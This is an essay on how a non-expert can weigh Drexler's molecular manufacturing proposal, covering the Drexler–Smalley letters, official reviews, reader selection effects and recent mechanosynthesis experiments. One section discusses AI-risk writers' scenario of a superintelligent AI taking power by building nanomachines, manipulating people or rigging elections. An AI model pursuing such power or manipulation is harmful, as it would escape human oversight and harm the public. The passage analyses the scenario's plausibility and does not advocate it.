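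Suppose a serious, qualified reader has a 30% chance of noticing a fatal error that is visible in the text, which is about the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found major errors. If readers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 49% with two readers, 17% with five and 3% with ten. The absence of a published refutation is therefore weak evidence that the text has no such error if only two of these readers looked, and much stronger evidence if ten did. Even with ten, it is almost no evidence about whether the argument is missing parts.

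The economist Robin Hanson knew one of Drexler's subjects well. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he praised Drexler as "admirably careful and expert" in exploratory engineering but faulted what he wrote outside his technical field. For example, Hanson denied that people made much richer by nanotechnology would stop working hard to get more. By Drexler's own 1987 rule about errors in a reader's field, Hanson's complaints count against the engineering too, but only a little, because many good engineers are poor economists.

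### Twenty steps and many alternatives

Even without any missing parts, a long argument can fail although each step is probably right. With 20 independent steps at 95% each, the chance that all of them hold is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

A reader who goes through the steps one at a time will find each convincing and will probably feel about 95% sure of the conclusion, when she should be 36% sure. To be 90% sure of it, she would need to be about 99.5% sure of each step, and nobody can be that sure of a step she has only read about.

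Drexler's answer is that an engineering proposal isn't a single chain. If one kind of motor doesn't work, the designer can use another. Freitas and Merkle report his example of a system with five essential parts: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Suppose there are ten possible designs for each part, and each design independently has a 50% chance of working. All ten designs for a part fail with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance that every part has at least one working design is:

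(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ = 0.995

With only one design for each part, the chance that all five parts work would be 0.5⁵, or 3%. Having alternatives makes success nearly certain, even though no single design has more than a 50% chance of working. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a speculative design because one component might fail. It also explains why Freitas and Merkle advise designers to stay where many similar designs would work and avoid overly "clever" ones.

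The calculation depends on the designs failing independently. Ten vacuum pump designs could all fail if, for instance, no material can make a tight enough seal at that scale. If each of the five parts has a 10% chance of a problem that defeats all its designs, and these problems are independent, the probability of success drops from 99.5% to 59%. At 20% it drops to 33%, about the same as for the chain of twenty steps. Adding more designs hardly helps, because the shared problem would defeat those too.

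Drexler's supporters and Moriarty disagree about whether the alternatives share a problem. Freitas and Merkle write that if one chemical reaction fails, designers can choose another, and that if every stiff material based on carbon and hydrogen fails, they still have the rest of the periodic table. In the comments on Soft Machines, a supporter argued that for many applications the chemistry doesn't matter much. Moriarty replied that he expected similar surface physics problems in any proposed system. If diamond covered with hydrogen is one of the few suitable surfaces, the rest of the periodic table offers fewer alternatives than it seems to.

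Safety margins are the other way to strengthen the chain. A step that needs a stiffness of 10 and has 20 is much more secure than one that barely succeeds, so we may be able to put 99.9% confidence in some of the twenty steps instead of 95%. But a margin protects only against getting an amount wrong. Making the arm ten times as stiff won't help if the molecule it carries bonds to the tool and stays there.

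The accountant can't settle this, but she can see which kind of support each step has. She could count only the alternatives that someone has described in detail for each part of the factory, not those an author assumes exist. Then she could check what the described alternatives have in common. If they all need a clean surface whose atoms stay put, she should count them as one alternative until she learns more about surfaces.

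### How readers turned it into belief

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the figures in Drexler's list. They relied on published reviews and on interviews with Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Chris Phoenix and Adam Marblestone instead of judging the technical arguments themselves. They reported that their interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of the technology was feasible in principle.

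This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Drexler and Phoenix were promoting the idea, so only three of the five could offer an outside opinion, and one of those three, Marblestone, was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The claim they agreed on was also vague, and Open Philanthropy had an incomplete sense of which materials, product sizes and speeds each person considered realistic. Jones can accept that "some form" is feasible, because cells are already an example, and still doubt the diamond factory. The interviews were more useful on timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that something powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial money and agreement on a route, while the other three expected it later.

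Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD who had spent about nine months of full-time work on the subject, put numbers on his beliefs in 2022. He divided the proposal into versions:

- The basic version is any set of molecular machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Ribosomes show that this is possible.
- The complex version uses very stiff parts in a vacuum and works at high speed. He gave it a 50% chance of being feasible in principle.
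- The economically important version also makes a wide range of high-performance products for no more than $1,000 a kilogram, and can produce its own weight in three days. He gave this a 10–50% chance if the complex version is feasible, and so 5–25% overall.

Splitting the claim up this way is very useful, because a reader who thinks about ribosomes may otherwise believe in the whole factory. Snodin gave the higher figures partly because nobody had shown the technology to be infeasible, despite some attention to the question. If Moriarty was right about how few physicists had read the book, that reason deserves little weight. Snodin also named ways the project could fail that a search for errors wouldn't uncover. There might be no suitable arrangement of atoms, since atoms come in a limited number of sizes, or the factory might need too much maintenance to be cheap. He called his probabilities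 very unstable, and 50% may mostly mean that he didn't know.

#### Reasoning from known physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defended Drexler's method in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* (2007). Some people called molecular nanotechnology pseudoscience because nobody had seen a nanofactory. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had seen a powered aeroplane fly before 1903, and that a quantitative theory of aerodynamics should outweigh the observation that flying machines crash. He argued that anyone who says a simulated molecular gear would behave differently in reality must either know of a flaw in the simulation or be inventing new physics.

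He is right that never having seen something is a poor argument against a detailed calculation. But a simulation shows how a gear would behave once it existed, and a critic doesn't have to invent any physics to doubt that anyone will find a way to make it. She can also doubt the simulation without naming a flaw in it, for example because she knows that such simulations rely on approximations and that nobody has tested them on objects like this.

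Yudkowsky's conclusion was more modest than his argument about the gear. He accepted that nobody had calculated the behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom, and that Drexler's reasoning might contain a hidden flaw. He called the feasibility of such machines a "best guess" that would not become a scientific belief until someone built one, but he thought it irrational to declare them impossible on a whim.

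#### Nanotechnology in arguments about AI risk

Some writers on AI risk have used Drexler's molecular machines as an example of how an AI much cleverer than people might gain power. The AI would design the machines and have them build whatever it needs. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post by leplen, who was finishing a PhD in computational materials science, asked whether this example helped the writers' case. Seeing so much physics "swept under the rug" had made leplen strongly suspect the work of a crackpot. Leplen thought the machines were less likely than human-level AI, but did not claim they were impossible. Leplen also thought the argument did not need them, since a very capable AI could manipulate people or rig elections.

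The objection uses the same arithmetic as the twenty steps, because an AI takeover using nanotechnology can't be more likely than an AI takeover by any means. One reply was that the writers meant nanotechnology only as an example of the least such an AI could do, so their argument needed only nanotechnology or something similarly powerful. That reply is fair if readers take the example that way, but a vivid example can easily become the part of the argument they remember and judge.

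Other commenters referred leplen to *Nanosystems*. Leplen had read a couple of chapters of the thesis in three days. One commenter wrote that a sceptic had to engage with the book's technical arguments "one by one" and show where they were weak, and that Yudkowsky probably trusted its physics. By this standard, anyone who hasn't refuted a long technical book has to accept its conclusion, and most of the people asking for the refutation were no more able to judge it than the accountant was. They were deferring to Yudkowsky, who was partly deferring to Drexler.

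Readers also came to believe more than Drexler had argued. A commenter who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology from about 1997 to 2003 thought Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went well beyond anything Drexler had claimed. *Nanosystems* is mainly about whether certain machines are possible. To build them quickly, an AI would also have to find a route to them and probably do many experiments. On Snodin's figures, an argument that requires the complex version has at most a 50% chance of being right, before accounting for those further steps.

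## Drexler and Smalley: choosing between experts who disagree

The accountant could ask what other experts thought of Drexler's idea instead of judging *Nanosystems* herself. In 2003 she would have found him in a public dispute with Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Smalley thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. Few critics could have been better qualified, but she would still have had to work out whether he was criticising the machines in the book.

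### Criticism before Smalley

Some of the arguments are older than the book. Simson Garfinkel, a journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected. Many laughed, and others refused to comment. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) contains his objections, Drexler's answers, and one further reply from each man.

Garfinkel argued that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but would need a lot of energy to release it. An arm might do better with groups of atoms, but he doubted that one arm could hold every group a builder might need. Drexler replied that assemblers would probably not build one atom at a time, and admitted that his wording had sometimes suggested they would. He said their arms would use specialised tools with standard handles to hold small reactive molecules.

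Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, told Garfinkel that some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer couldn't exist. One contained a ring of four carbon atoms, which is notoriously unstable. Drexler answered that these rings react when they meet one another, and a solid machine would keep them apart. He telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed. We have only Drexler's account of the call, but his chemical point is reasonable. The exchange shows that an expert's quick reaction to a drawing may differ from his considered opinion of the design.

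Garfinkel also saw why the argument was hard to settle. If he proved that one arrangement of atoms was unstable, Drexler could propose another. An engineer is entitled to do that, but it means a critic can be right about every structure he examines without refuting the general claim.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's two best-known objections were circulating by 1997, when an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* named both. His September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, brought them to a much larger audience. Its subtitle said that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. Finney (2001) copied out the article's main argument in an email headed *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*.

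Smalley's "fat fingers" objection starts from the fact that the electrons holding one atom in place respond to the position of every other atom nearby. He inferred that a robot adding an atom to a structure must control all the neighbouring atoms too, and that each would need its own arm. The reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, and the arms are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't room for them all.

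Smalley's geometry is sound. A square one nanometre on a side has room for about nine rods 0.3 nanometres thick, and rods that thin would shake too much to steer anything accurately. The weak point is his premise that each atom needs an arm. Chemists run reactions every day without holding any of the atoms, because existing bonds keep most of them in place. According to Freitas and Merkle, who support Drexler, Smalley also changed his count of the atoms involved. He first said that chemistry involves at least ten atoms moving together, which excludes many familiar reactions, and later said five to fifteen.

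The "sticky fingers" objection is that the atom being moved will bond to the arm, so that the arm often can't release it in the right place. This is Garfinkel's objection again, and it applies to molecules as well as to single atoms. Whether the arm can let go depends on which bond is stronger. If a molecule can settle either on the tool or on the workpiece, and nowhere else, a standard result from physics gives the odds that it stays on the tool:

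P(stays on tool) / P(moves to workpiece) = e^(−ΔE / kT)

Here ΔE is how much more tightly the molecule binds to the workpiece than to the tool, and kT is the thermal energy used to calculate how much the arm shakes. For a part that takes a million placements to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, each placement must fail less than about once in ten million tries. The formula gives that failure rate when ΔE is about 16 times kT, or 6.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is roughly a ninth of the energy of an ordinary carbon-carbon bond, so the requirement doesn't look hopeless.

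Smalley wrote only that release would "often" be impossible. This doesn't support his conclusion that assemblers will never exist, since a designer can choose tools that do release the molecule. But the formula assumes that the molecule can end up in only two places. A real molecule might bond to the wrong neighbour or pull an atom off the surface, and in 2003 Smalley shifted his argument towards that problem.

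### The letters of 2003

Drexler answered with an open letter, which the Foresight Institute sent to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not individual atoms, and that assemblers, like enzymes (the proteins that speed up and direct reactions in living cells), neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers". That is a fair description of his technical papers, which go back to 1981, but he had conceded in 1990 that his popular language suggested something else. In the letter, he also asked Smalley to help correct the record by supporting an independent scientific review.

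Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the letter and three others that December. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

Smalley apologised for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him in nanotechnology. He took Drexler to have agreed that fingers would never work, and argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. On the comparison with enzymes, he asked where an assembler would get something like an enzyme and how it would detect when it needed replacing. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that water destroys, and no living thing makes steel, copper or silicon crystals. If Drexler meant an equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, it had "eluded us for centuries".

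Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little of it. More importantly, Drexler had mentioned enzymes only as examples of things that position molecules without fingers, and had not proposed using them in his factory.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, no living cells and no swarms of roaming robots. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and a solvent would be unnecessary for three jobs it normally does:

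- A solvent lets molecules drift until they meet. In the factory, machines would carry them.
- It surrounds a reaction and can make it easier. Drexler would fix suitable groups of atoms beside the reaction site to produce the same effect.
- It keeps supplying fresh collisions. An arm would hold two molecules in the best position while their own vibrations brought them together more than a trillion times a second.

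Drexler added that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors by depositing them from a gas, with no liquid present. This is a good answer to Smalley's claim about chemistry's need for water, but it doesn't show that a machine can do the same one molecule at a time.

The magazine also printed a drawing of one reaction Drexler had in mind. A tool presses a reactive carbon fragment into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the fragment, and pulls away to break the other. This directly answers the sticky fingers objection, but only for one reaction and only on paper.

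Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He accepted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but thought it would usually get the wrong reaction. Drexler had said that a designer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". He thought that steering a reaction would take a large, elaborate group of atoms around the site, something like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

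Drexler's figure of a trillion collisions a second doesn't remove this worry. At a million operations a second, each pair of molecules has time to collide about a million times per operation. If a wrong reaction between those two molecules has a one-in-a-million chance at each collision, it will happen in about 63% of operations, or fewer if the right reaction sometimes happens first. Holding the molecules in place keeps them from meeting other molecules, but a designer still has to find pairs that react in only one way in that position.

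The objections therefore differ a good deal in how well they fit the machines that Drexler had published:

| Objection | Does it apply to the factory in *Nanosystems*? |
|---|---|
| Each atom near the reaction needs its own arm | No. The factory's arms hold molecules, and bonds hold the other atoms |
| The tool can't release what it carries | Yes. Every tool in the design has to let go |
| Enzymes need water | No, though the early machines on the way to the factory would use biological molecules in water |
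| Few reactions will work reliably enough | Yes. The factory needs enough reliable reactions to build all its own parts |

Smalley spent most of his effort on the two objections that don't apply. He raised the question of the short list only in his closing letter, which Drexler had no space to answer. Thirteen years earlier, Garfinkel had asked much the same question about how a limited range of tools could build a wide variety of products, and Drexler had replied that organic chemists, living organisms and home workshops all do this. But none of those examples shows which reactions a stiff arm could carry out in a vacuum.

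Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". He had recently spoken to about 700 school students in Houston, and nearly half of the best essays they wrote for the event assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. His concern was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether an assembler can be built.

### Two official reviews

Drexler had asked for an independent review. In 2004 two British national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, reported that they had seen nothing in peer-reviewed journals showing that such machines were possible. They had also seen no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry.

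Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the Royal Society's report dealt with Drexler's idea. Those pages cited the correspondence between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard. Someone who counted Smalley and the Royal Society as two independent opinions would therefore count part of Smalley's twice. The pages also seemed to be about the small mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation* rather than the factory.

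The statement about the literature is also surprising, because the publications listed with Drexler's open letter include a 1995 paper on molecular manufacturing in *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's own journal. Perhaps the reviewers meant experimental evidence, of which there was very little. If so, their complaint was that nobody had built such a machine, which Drexler had never denied.

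The American review of 2006 was more careful. Congress had asked whether this kind of manufacturing was feasible, and a National Research Council committee gave the question about four pages. It named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it thought nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such a system could perform, its speed or its error rate. Smalley had argued that the list of possible reactions would be short, so the committee left his best question open.

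The committee added that modelling a stable structure doesn't show how to build it, and that the necessary tools did not yet exist. It wanted experiments that would demonstrate the key principles one at a time. This was a better response than "never", because both sides could see what evidence would change the answer.

Open Philanthropy's account of the reviews comes from Nick Beckstead, who disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler. That is a reason to check his description of the reviews, but their page counts and citations are easy to verify. None of the five people he interviewed suggested that the letters had settled whether the technology was feasible.

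### Goldman's five sources in 2003

A novice who read the letters when they appeared had neither the American review nor the British one, but she did have some evidence of each kind Goldman lists.

Drexler did better in the argument itself. He answered the fingers objection directly, and Smalley's reply depended on treating a comparison with enzymes as a proposal to use them. When Drexler corrected this, Smalley accused him of having "walked out of the room". A novice could follow this without knowing any chemistry, and could reasonably conclude that Smalley had not studied the design closely. She could conclude nothing about the short list of reactions, because Drexler had referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis and she couldn't judge it.

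Showing that Smalley was describing a different machine helps Drexler less than it seems to. Suppose the novice starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Drexler's machine is possible. She also thinks a chemist of Smalley's standing would call a technology impossible in 90% of cases where it is impossible, and in 40% of cases where it isn't. Smalley's verdict lowers her estimate to about 5%. If she learns that he was describing a different machine, his verdict becomes very weak evidence about Drexler's, and she should return to roughly 10%. She has no reason to go higher, because a bad objection to a proposal is not evidence that the proposal would work.

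Counting experts would have favoured Smalley. Garfinkel had found many scientists who dismissed Drexler's idea, and Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* reports that some accused him of ignoring basic chemistry by supposing that atoms could be arranged in any structure. But many of these opinions may have concerned a popular version of his work. Danheiser told Drexler that he had heard seriously distorted second-hand accounts of it. Drexler's supporters were hardly more independent. The eight people who signed a reply to Smalley's 2001 article included Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler. Their agreement adds little to his own opinion, for the reason Goldman gives about a guru's disciples.

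Smalley clearly had the stronger credentials. MIT Technology Review called him one of the country's most respected chemists, while Drexler had a doctorate in a subject he had largely created and led an institute he had co-founded. The remaining question was also about chemistry, where Smalley's training counted most. But his Nobel Prize was for discovering a molecule, and neither man had ever built anything with a mechanosynthetic tool. Smalley also asked about power, conveyors, control and error correction, on which a chemist has no special authority.

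Their interests didn't help her choose, because each man had a motive to exaggerate and she couldn't tell whose was stronger. Smalley directed a $33 million centre for nanoscale research and had campaigned for a national programme. He feared that frightening stories about nanotechnology would reduce public support for it, and he had told Chemical & Engineering News in 2000 that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" shouldn't scare people away from the field. That gave him a motive to say "impossible" when he could only defend "very difficult". Drexler had spent more than twenty years on his proposal, and his reputation depended on it. He also told readers that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament, the kind of claim that makes people want to believe a technology is coming.

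Their track records should have been the best evidence, but in 2003 there was little to examine. A biochemist could have told the novice how Drexler's 1981 forecast about protein design was holding up, but this would have been only a small point in his favour, because the forecast concerned just the first step towards his factory. Smalley had an outstanding record as an experimenter, but no comparable record of forecasting what other people would fail to build.

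Drexler appealed to a different track record, that of scientists who call something impossible. He ended his open letter with Smalley's own remark that such scientists are "probably wrong". Freitas and Merkle recall the adviser who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. People remember such stories because the experts were wrong, and rarely talk about the many scientists who correctly said that a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work. A novice therefore can't use these stories to estimate how often such verdicts fail.

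Most novices would probably have sided with Smalley because his stronger credentials are easy to see, and that would have been a reasonable starting point. But a reader who compared his objections with Drexler's design should have kept only a modest part of that confidence and concluded that the letters left the main question unanswered.

### If it were wrong, would someone have shown it?

Each man also drew a conclusion from what the other had failed to produce. Drexler wrote that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might lead an observer to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism, and that his own analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea couldn't work. Smalley's inference is plainly bad, since people often believe in projects they don't yet know how to complete. Drexler's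 is more tempting, because one would expect someone to have pointed out a fatal error in a famous design by now.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed reasoning of this form, which we use all the time. A person who follows the news and has heard nothing about the death of a president can reasonably believe that the president is alive. On Goldberg's account, this requires that someone covers the subject and would reliably discover and report the death, that enough time has passed for the report to appear, and that it would probably have reached her. For a technical proposal, this means that qualified people examined it, they had reason to publish what they found, and the listener would have heard of it.

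The argument needs every condition to hold, so a weakness in any one of them undermines it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a qualified reader would have found a fatal error if there was one, a 90% chance that the reader would then have published it, and a 90% chance that the accountant would then have heard about it. If the design is wrong, she has a 73% chance (0.9³) of hearing about an error and a 27% chance of hearing nothing. If she is certain to hear nothing when the design is right, then silence is 3.7 times as likely with a right design as with a wrong one, and it raises her probability that the design is right from 10% to 29%. With chances of 30%, 30% and 50%, the ratio is 1.05 and her probability stays at about 10%.

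The lower figures seem closer to the truth for *Nanosystems*. The main evidence is Moriarty's remark that few physicists had read the book. On Soft Machines, he guessed that almost no papers on fullerenes and nanotubes cited Drexler. He also said that none of the roughly thirty students who had worked in his group at Nottingham had come to the field because of Drexler. Citations are a crude guide to who has read a book, but if scientists had scrutinised the design for a decade, there would be more evidence of it.

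Those who did read it had little reason to publish. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate in chemistry at MIT, told Garfinkel that chemists in his field can't publish a prediction without experimental results. A chemist refuting somebody else's prediction would face the same obstacle. He would also gain little credit, since most colleagues already thought the idea was science fiction, and Drexler could always propose a different arrangement of atoms.

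It is harder to say whether the accountant would have heard about any errors that experts found. She would certainly have heard of Smalley, but his fame may have made things worse, because people who had read about his "fat fingers" objection could think they knew the scientific case against Drexler. Experts weren't completely silent, though. In letters to Phoenix that he planned to publish on a blog, Moriarty raised more detailed objections about how atoms behave on real surfaces, including what he called "key problems" with some of the proposed reactions.

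#### Asking critics for specifics

Phoenix, then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the most demanding version of the argument from silence in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. He argued that scientists should check Drexler's work for specific errors, and that a scientist who says it can't work but doesn't identify an error is being unscientific. This was a fair complaint against Smalley, who had said "never" based on an objection to a different machine from Drexler's.

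Phoenix didn't claim that the design must be right because no one had found an error in it. He thought scientists needn't endorse it, but should say "I don't know" and wait to see whether engineers could make it work. The National Research Council committee later did something close to that. But he also thought that any scientist who rejects the proposal without specifics is probably behaving improperly. That is too strict, because a scientist may reasonably doubt a long design on the grounds that most such designs fail, or that it leaves out parts nobody knows how to make. These grounds don't identify a specific error or justify saying the design will never work, but they do justify giving it a low probability.

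Phoenix complained that scientists tell their students not to read Drexler's claims, and certainly not to investigate them. If that is true, it is unfair to Drexler, but it also means that the people best able to find a fatal error weren't looking for one. Drexler's supporters therefore can't make this complaint and also count the lack of a refutation in his favour.

#### Who keeps reading

Suppose the accountant sets aside the scientists who never opened the book and asks only those who have studied it closely. Most of them may well accept it. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this can happen even when an argument is wrong. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find it unconvincing move on to something else. The others raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, after which some of them leave too. After several rounds, most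 of the doubters have left, so nearly everyone who remains believes the claim.

Suppose that a case has five parts and that each reader has a 70% chance of finding any one of them convincing, whether or not the conclusion is true. Out of 1,000 readers, 168 will accept all five, and the other 832 will stop at the first part they reject. The believers can then truthfully say that everyone who has studied the whole case accepts it. They can also say that most readers don't share any particular sceptic's objection, since 70% of readers accept each part. Yet if all 1,000 had read to the end, 83% would have rejected at least one part.

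Nobody has counted Drexler's readers in this way, but there are signs of the same process. Garfinkel described a student group at MIT, made up of computer scientists rather than chemists and physicists, that discussed how nanorobots would affect society and assumed that some version of them would work. The scientist interviewed by the Los Angeles Times in 1997 said the community was in many ways "a fan club". The accountant may also be an example. She spent a winter on five hundred pages partly because the early ones impressed her, and someone who found them implausible would have stopped.

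Selection can also mislead in the other direction. A chemist who thinks the idea is absurd after reading a newspaper article won't spend months on the book, so the scientists who most firmly reject the idea may be the least familiar with it. The accountant should therefore give extra weight to Jones and Moriarty, who read the book and found no obvious errors, but didn't become believers.

The accountant would learn even more from readers whom somebody else had chosen and paid to finish. That is the best reason for the independent review Drexler wanted. Suppose a funder picked ten chemists and surface physicists with no stake in the outcome, and asked each to work through the proposed reactions and publish the result. If they reported no fatal errors, that would be some evidence that there were none, because they would have looked, they would have had to report what they found, and the accountant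 would know where to find the reports. A committee assessing a whole national programme couldn't provide that evidence in four pages.

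## Building with single molecules in the laboratory: what experiments have settled

In 2003 Drexler and Smalley were arguing about reactions that nobody had tried. Philip Moriarty worked with single molecules, so he was well placed to say what trying them would involve. In late 2004 he wrote a detailed critique of Robert Freitas's plan for the first steps in building with diamond. Chris Phoenix replied, and Richard Jones published their 56 pages of letters as *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines.

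### Moriarty's standard

Moriarty compared individual reactions to a computer's machine language, the basic instructions on which every program depends. He thought Drexler had planned a factory without working out these reactions. For example, one drawing in *Nanosystems* shows two tools meeting at right angles at a single hydrogen atom. Moriarty said that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would obstruct each other. A commenter called Hal objected that the drawing showed a mature technology, so the bluntness of present-day tips was irrelevant. Moriarty replied that surface physics limits the shape of any tip, present or future. They couldn't settle this because the drawing omitted most of both tools.

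Moriarty also caught what looks like a mistake. Drexler had written that scanning a broad bead over a plate of smaller, molecule-tipped beads would give a low-resolution image of the plate. Moriarty pointed out that each sharp molecule would instead produce its own sharp image of the broad bead, and that these images would overlap. The mistake doesn't affect Drexler's main argument. Twenty years later, other researchers built a microscope that uses the effect Moriarty described.

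Moriarty's most useful contribution was a strict standard for success. On Soft Machines, he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step of the kind outlined in *Nanosystems*, and that he knew of no group trying to. Drexler's supporters disagreed. At a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing cited a 1999 experiment at Cornell University in which two researchers picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with a microscope tip and bonded it to a single iron atom. The experiment didn't meet Moriarty's standard because an electric current drove the transfer and the tip wasn't a molecule chosen for the job.

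Moriarty said the most basic tool that would count uses an ethynyl radical, a pair of carbon atoms with an unpaired electron, to pull a hydrogen atom off a surface. He also warned that one successful cycle of reactions would not "open the flood gates". Reliability would matter most, and one proposed tool had succeeded only 20% of the time in simulation.

### Twenty slow years

Moriarty and Freitas then agreed to work together and to submit any results for publication, whether they helped or hurt the case for mechanosynthesis. In 2008 Moriarty's group began trying mechanosynthesis on diamond. Ten months of work produced a few poorly resolved images. After about a year the group switched to silicon, which went much better. Moriarty had agreed with Drexler's theoretical reasons for choosing diamond, but nothing in them indicated how hard it would be to image the surface clearly.

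Other laboratories made partial progress. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than three decades of experiments in which researchers slid atoms across surfaces, lifted molecules and transferred single atoms. A US Department of Energy project aimed to sharpen a microscope's tip by moving it against a fixed molecule that pulls atoms off it.

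Meanwhile, the work of Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle became hard for outsiders to follow. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a scientist in the field, says that academic papers on building with diamond stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says that the scientist had joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. One reader of the blog complained of being unable to tell from the patents whether anyone had tried the ideas.

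The accountant could have concluded very little from the lack of published results in 2023, because the people most likely to have results worked for a company that was filing patents. An outsider could easily have taken their silence as a sign of failure.

### How the Ottawa experiments work

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine needle just above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so experimenters can use it to map the surface's atoms. But the needle is a poor chemical tool, because experimenters rarely know how the atoms at its end are arranged.

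Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. They scattered tall molecules over a flat piece of silicon and moved a much blunter piece of silicon above them. The blunt piece ends in a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. Each molecule acts as a needle and produces an image of the terrace, and where two molecules stand close together their images overlap, as Moriarty had predicted. The team builds on the terrace, so one molecule can react with it and the next can image the result.

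The molecules have to stand upright and stay in place. Somewhereville's design rules include a rigid body, flexible legs that match the spacing of the silicon atoms, and a reactive end that points away from the surface. For building, the company uses a molecule with a rigid cage, three legs and a head of two carbon atoms. A germanium atom joins the head to the cage, and an iodine atom caps the head.

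Cowie and colleagues place a pair of carbon atoms like this, at 4 K (−269 °C) and in a vacuum:

1. They choose an upright molecule and find a clean part of the terrace, where hydrogen atoms cover the silicon.
2. They use pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive silicon atoms on either side of a narrow trough.
3. Away from the building site, they raise the voltage to strip the iodine off the molecule. Its two-carbon head is now an ethynyl radical.
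4. They line up the head with the middle of the reactive pair, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
5. They bring the surfaces together, draw them apart and take a picture. If nothing has changed, they go 0.05 nanometres closer and try again.
6. At some depth, the outer carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
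7. They move to an unused molecule and take a closer picture to check the result.

Voltage helps prepare the site and the tool, but only mechanical movement makes the new bond. Barrera and colleagues calculated how this works for the simpler job of removing hydrogen. When the surfaces are far apart, the hydrogen atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. The thermal energy kT at the temperature of the experiment is about 0.0004 electronvolts, so heat won't get it across. As the surfaces approach each other, the barrier disappears and the atom moves to the tool. Heat usually gets molecules over such barriers in a flask, but Drexler had proposed that a machine could do it by pushing.

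### How often it works

Barrera and colleagues removed hydrogen with the ethynyl tool that Moriarty had named, although from silicon, not diamond. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon, with no hydrogen covering it. The results so far are:

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
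| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a special tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a special tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

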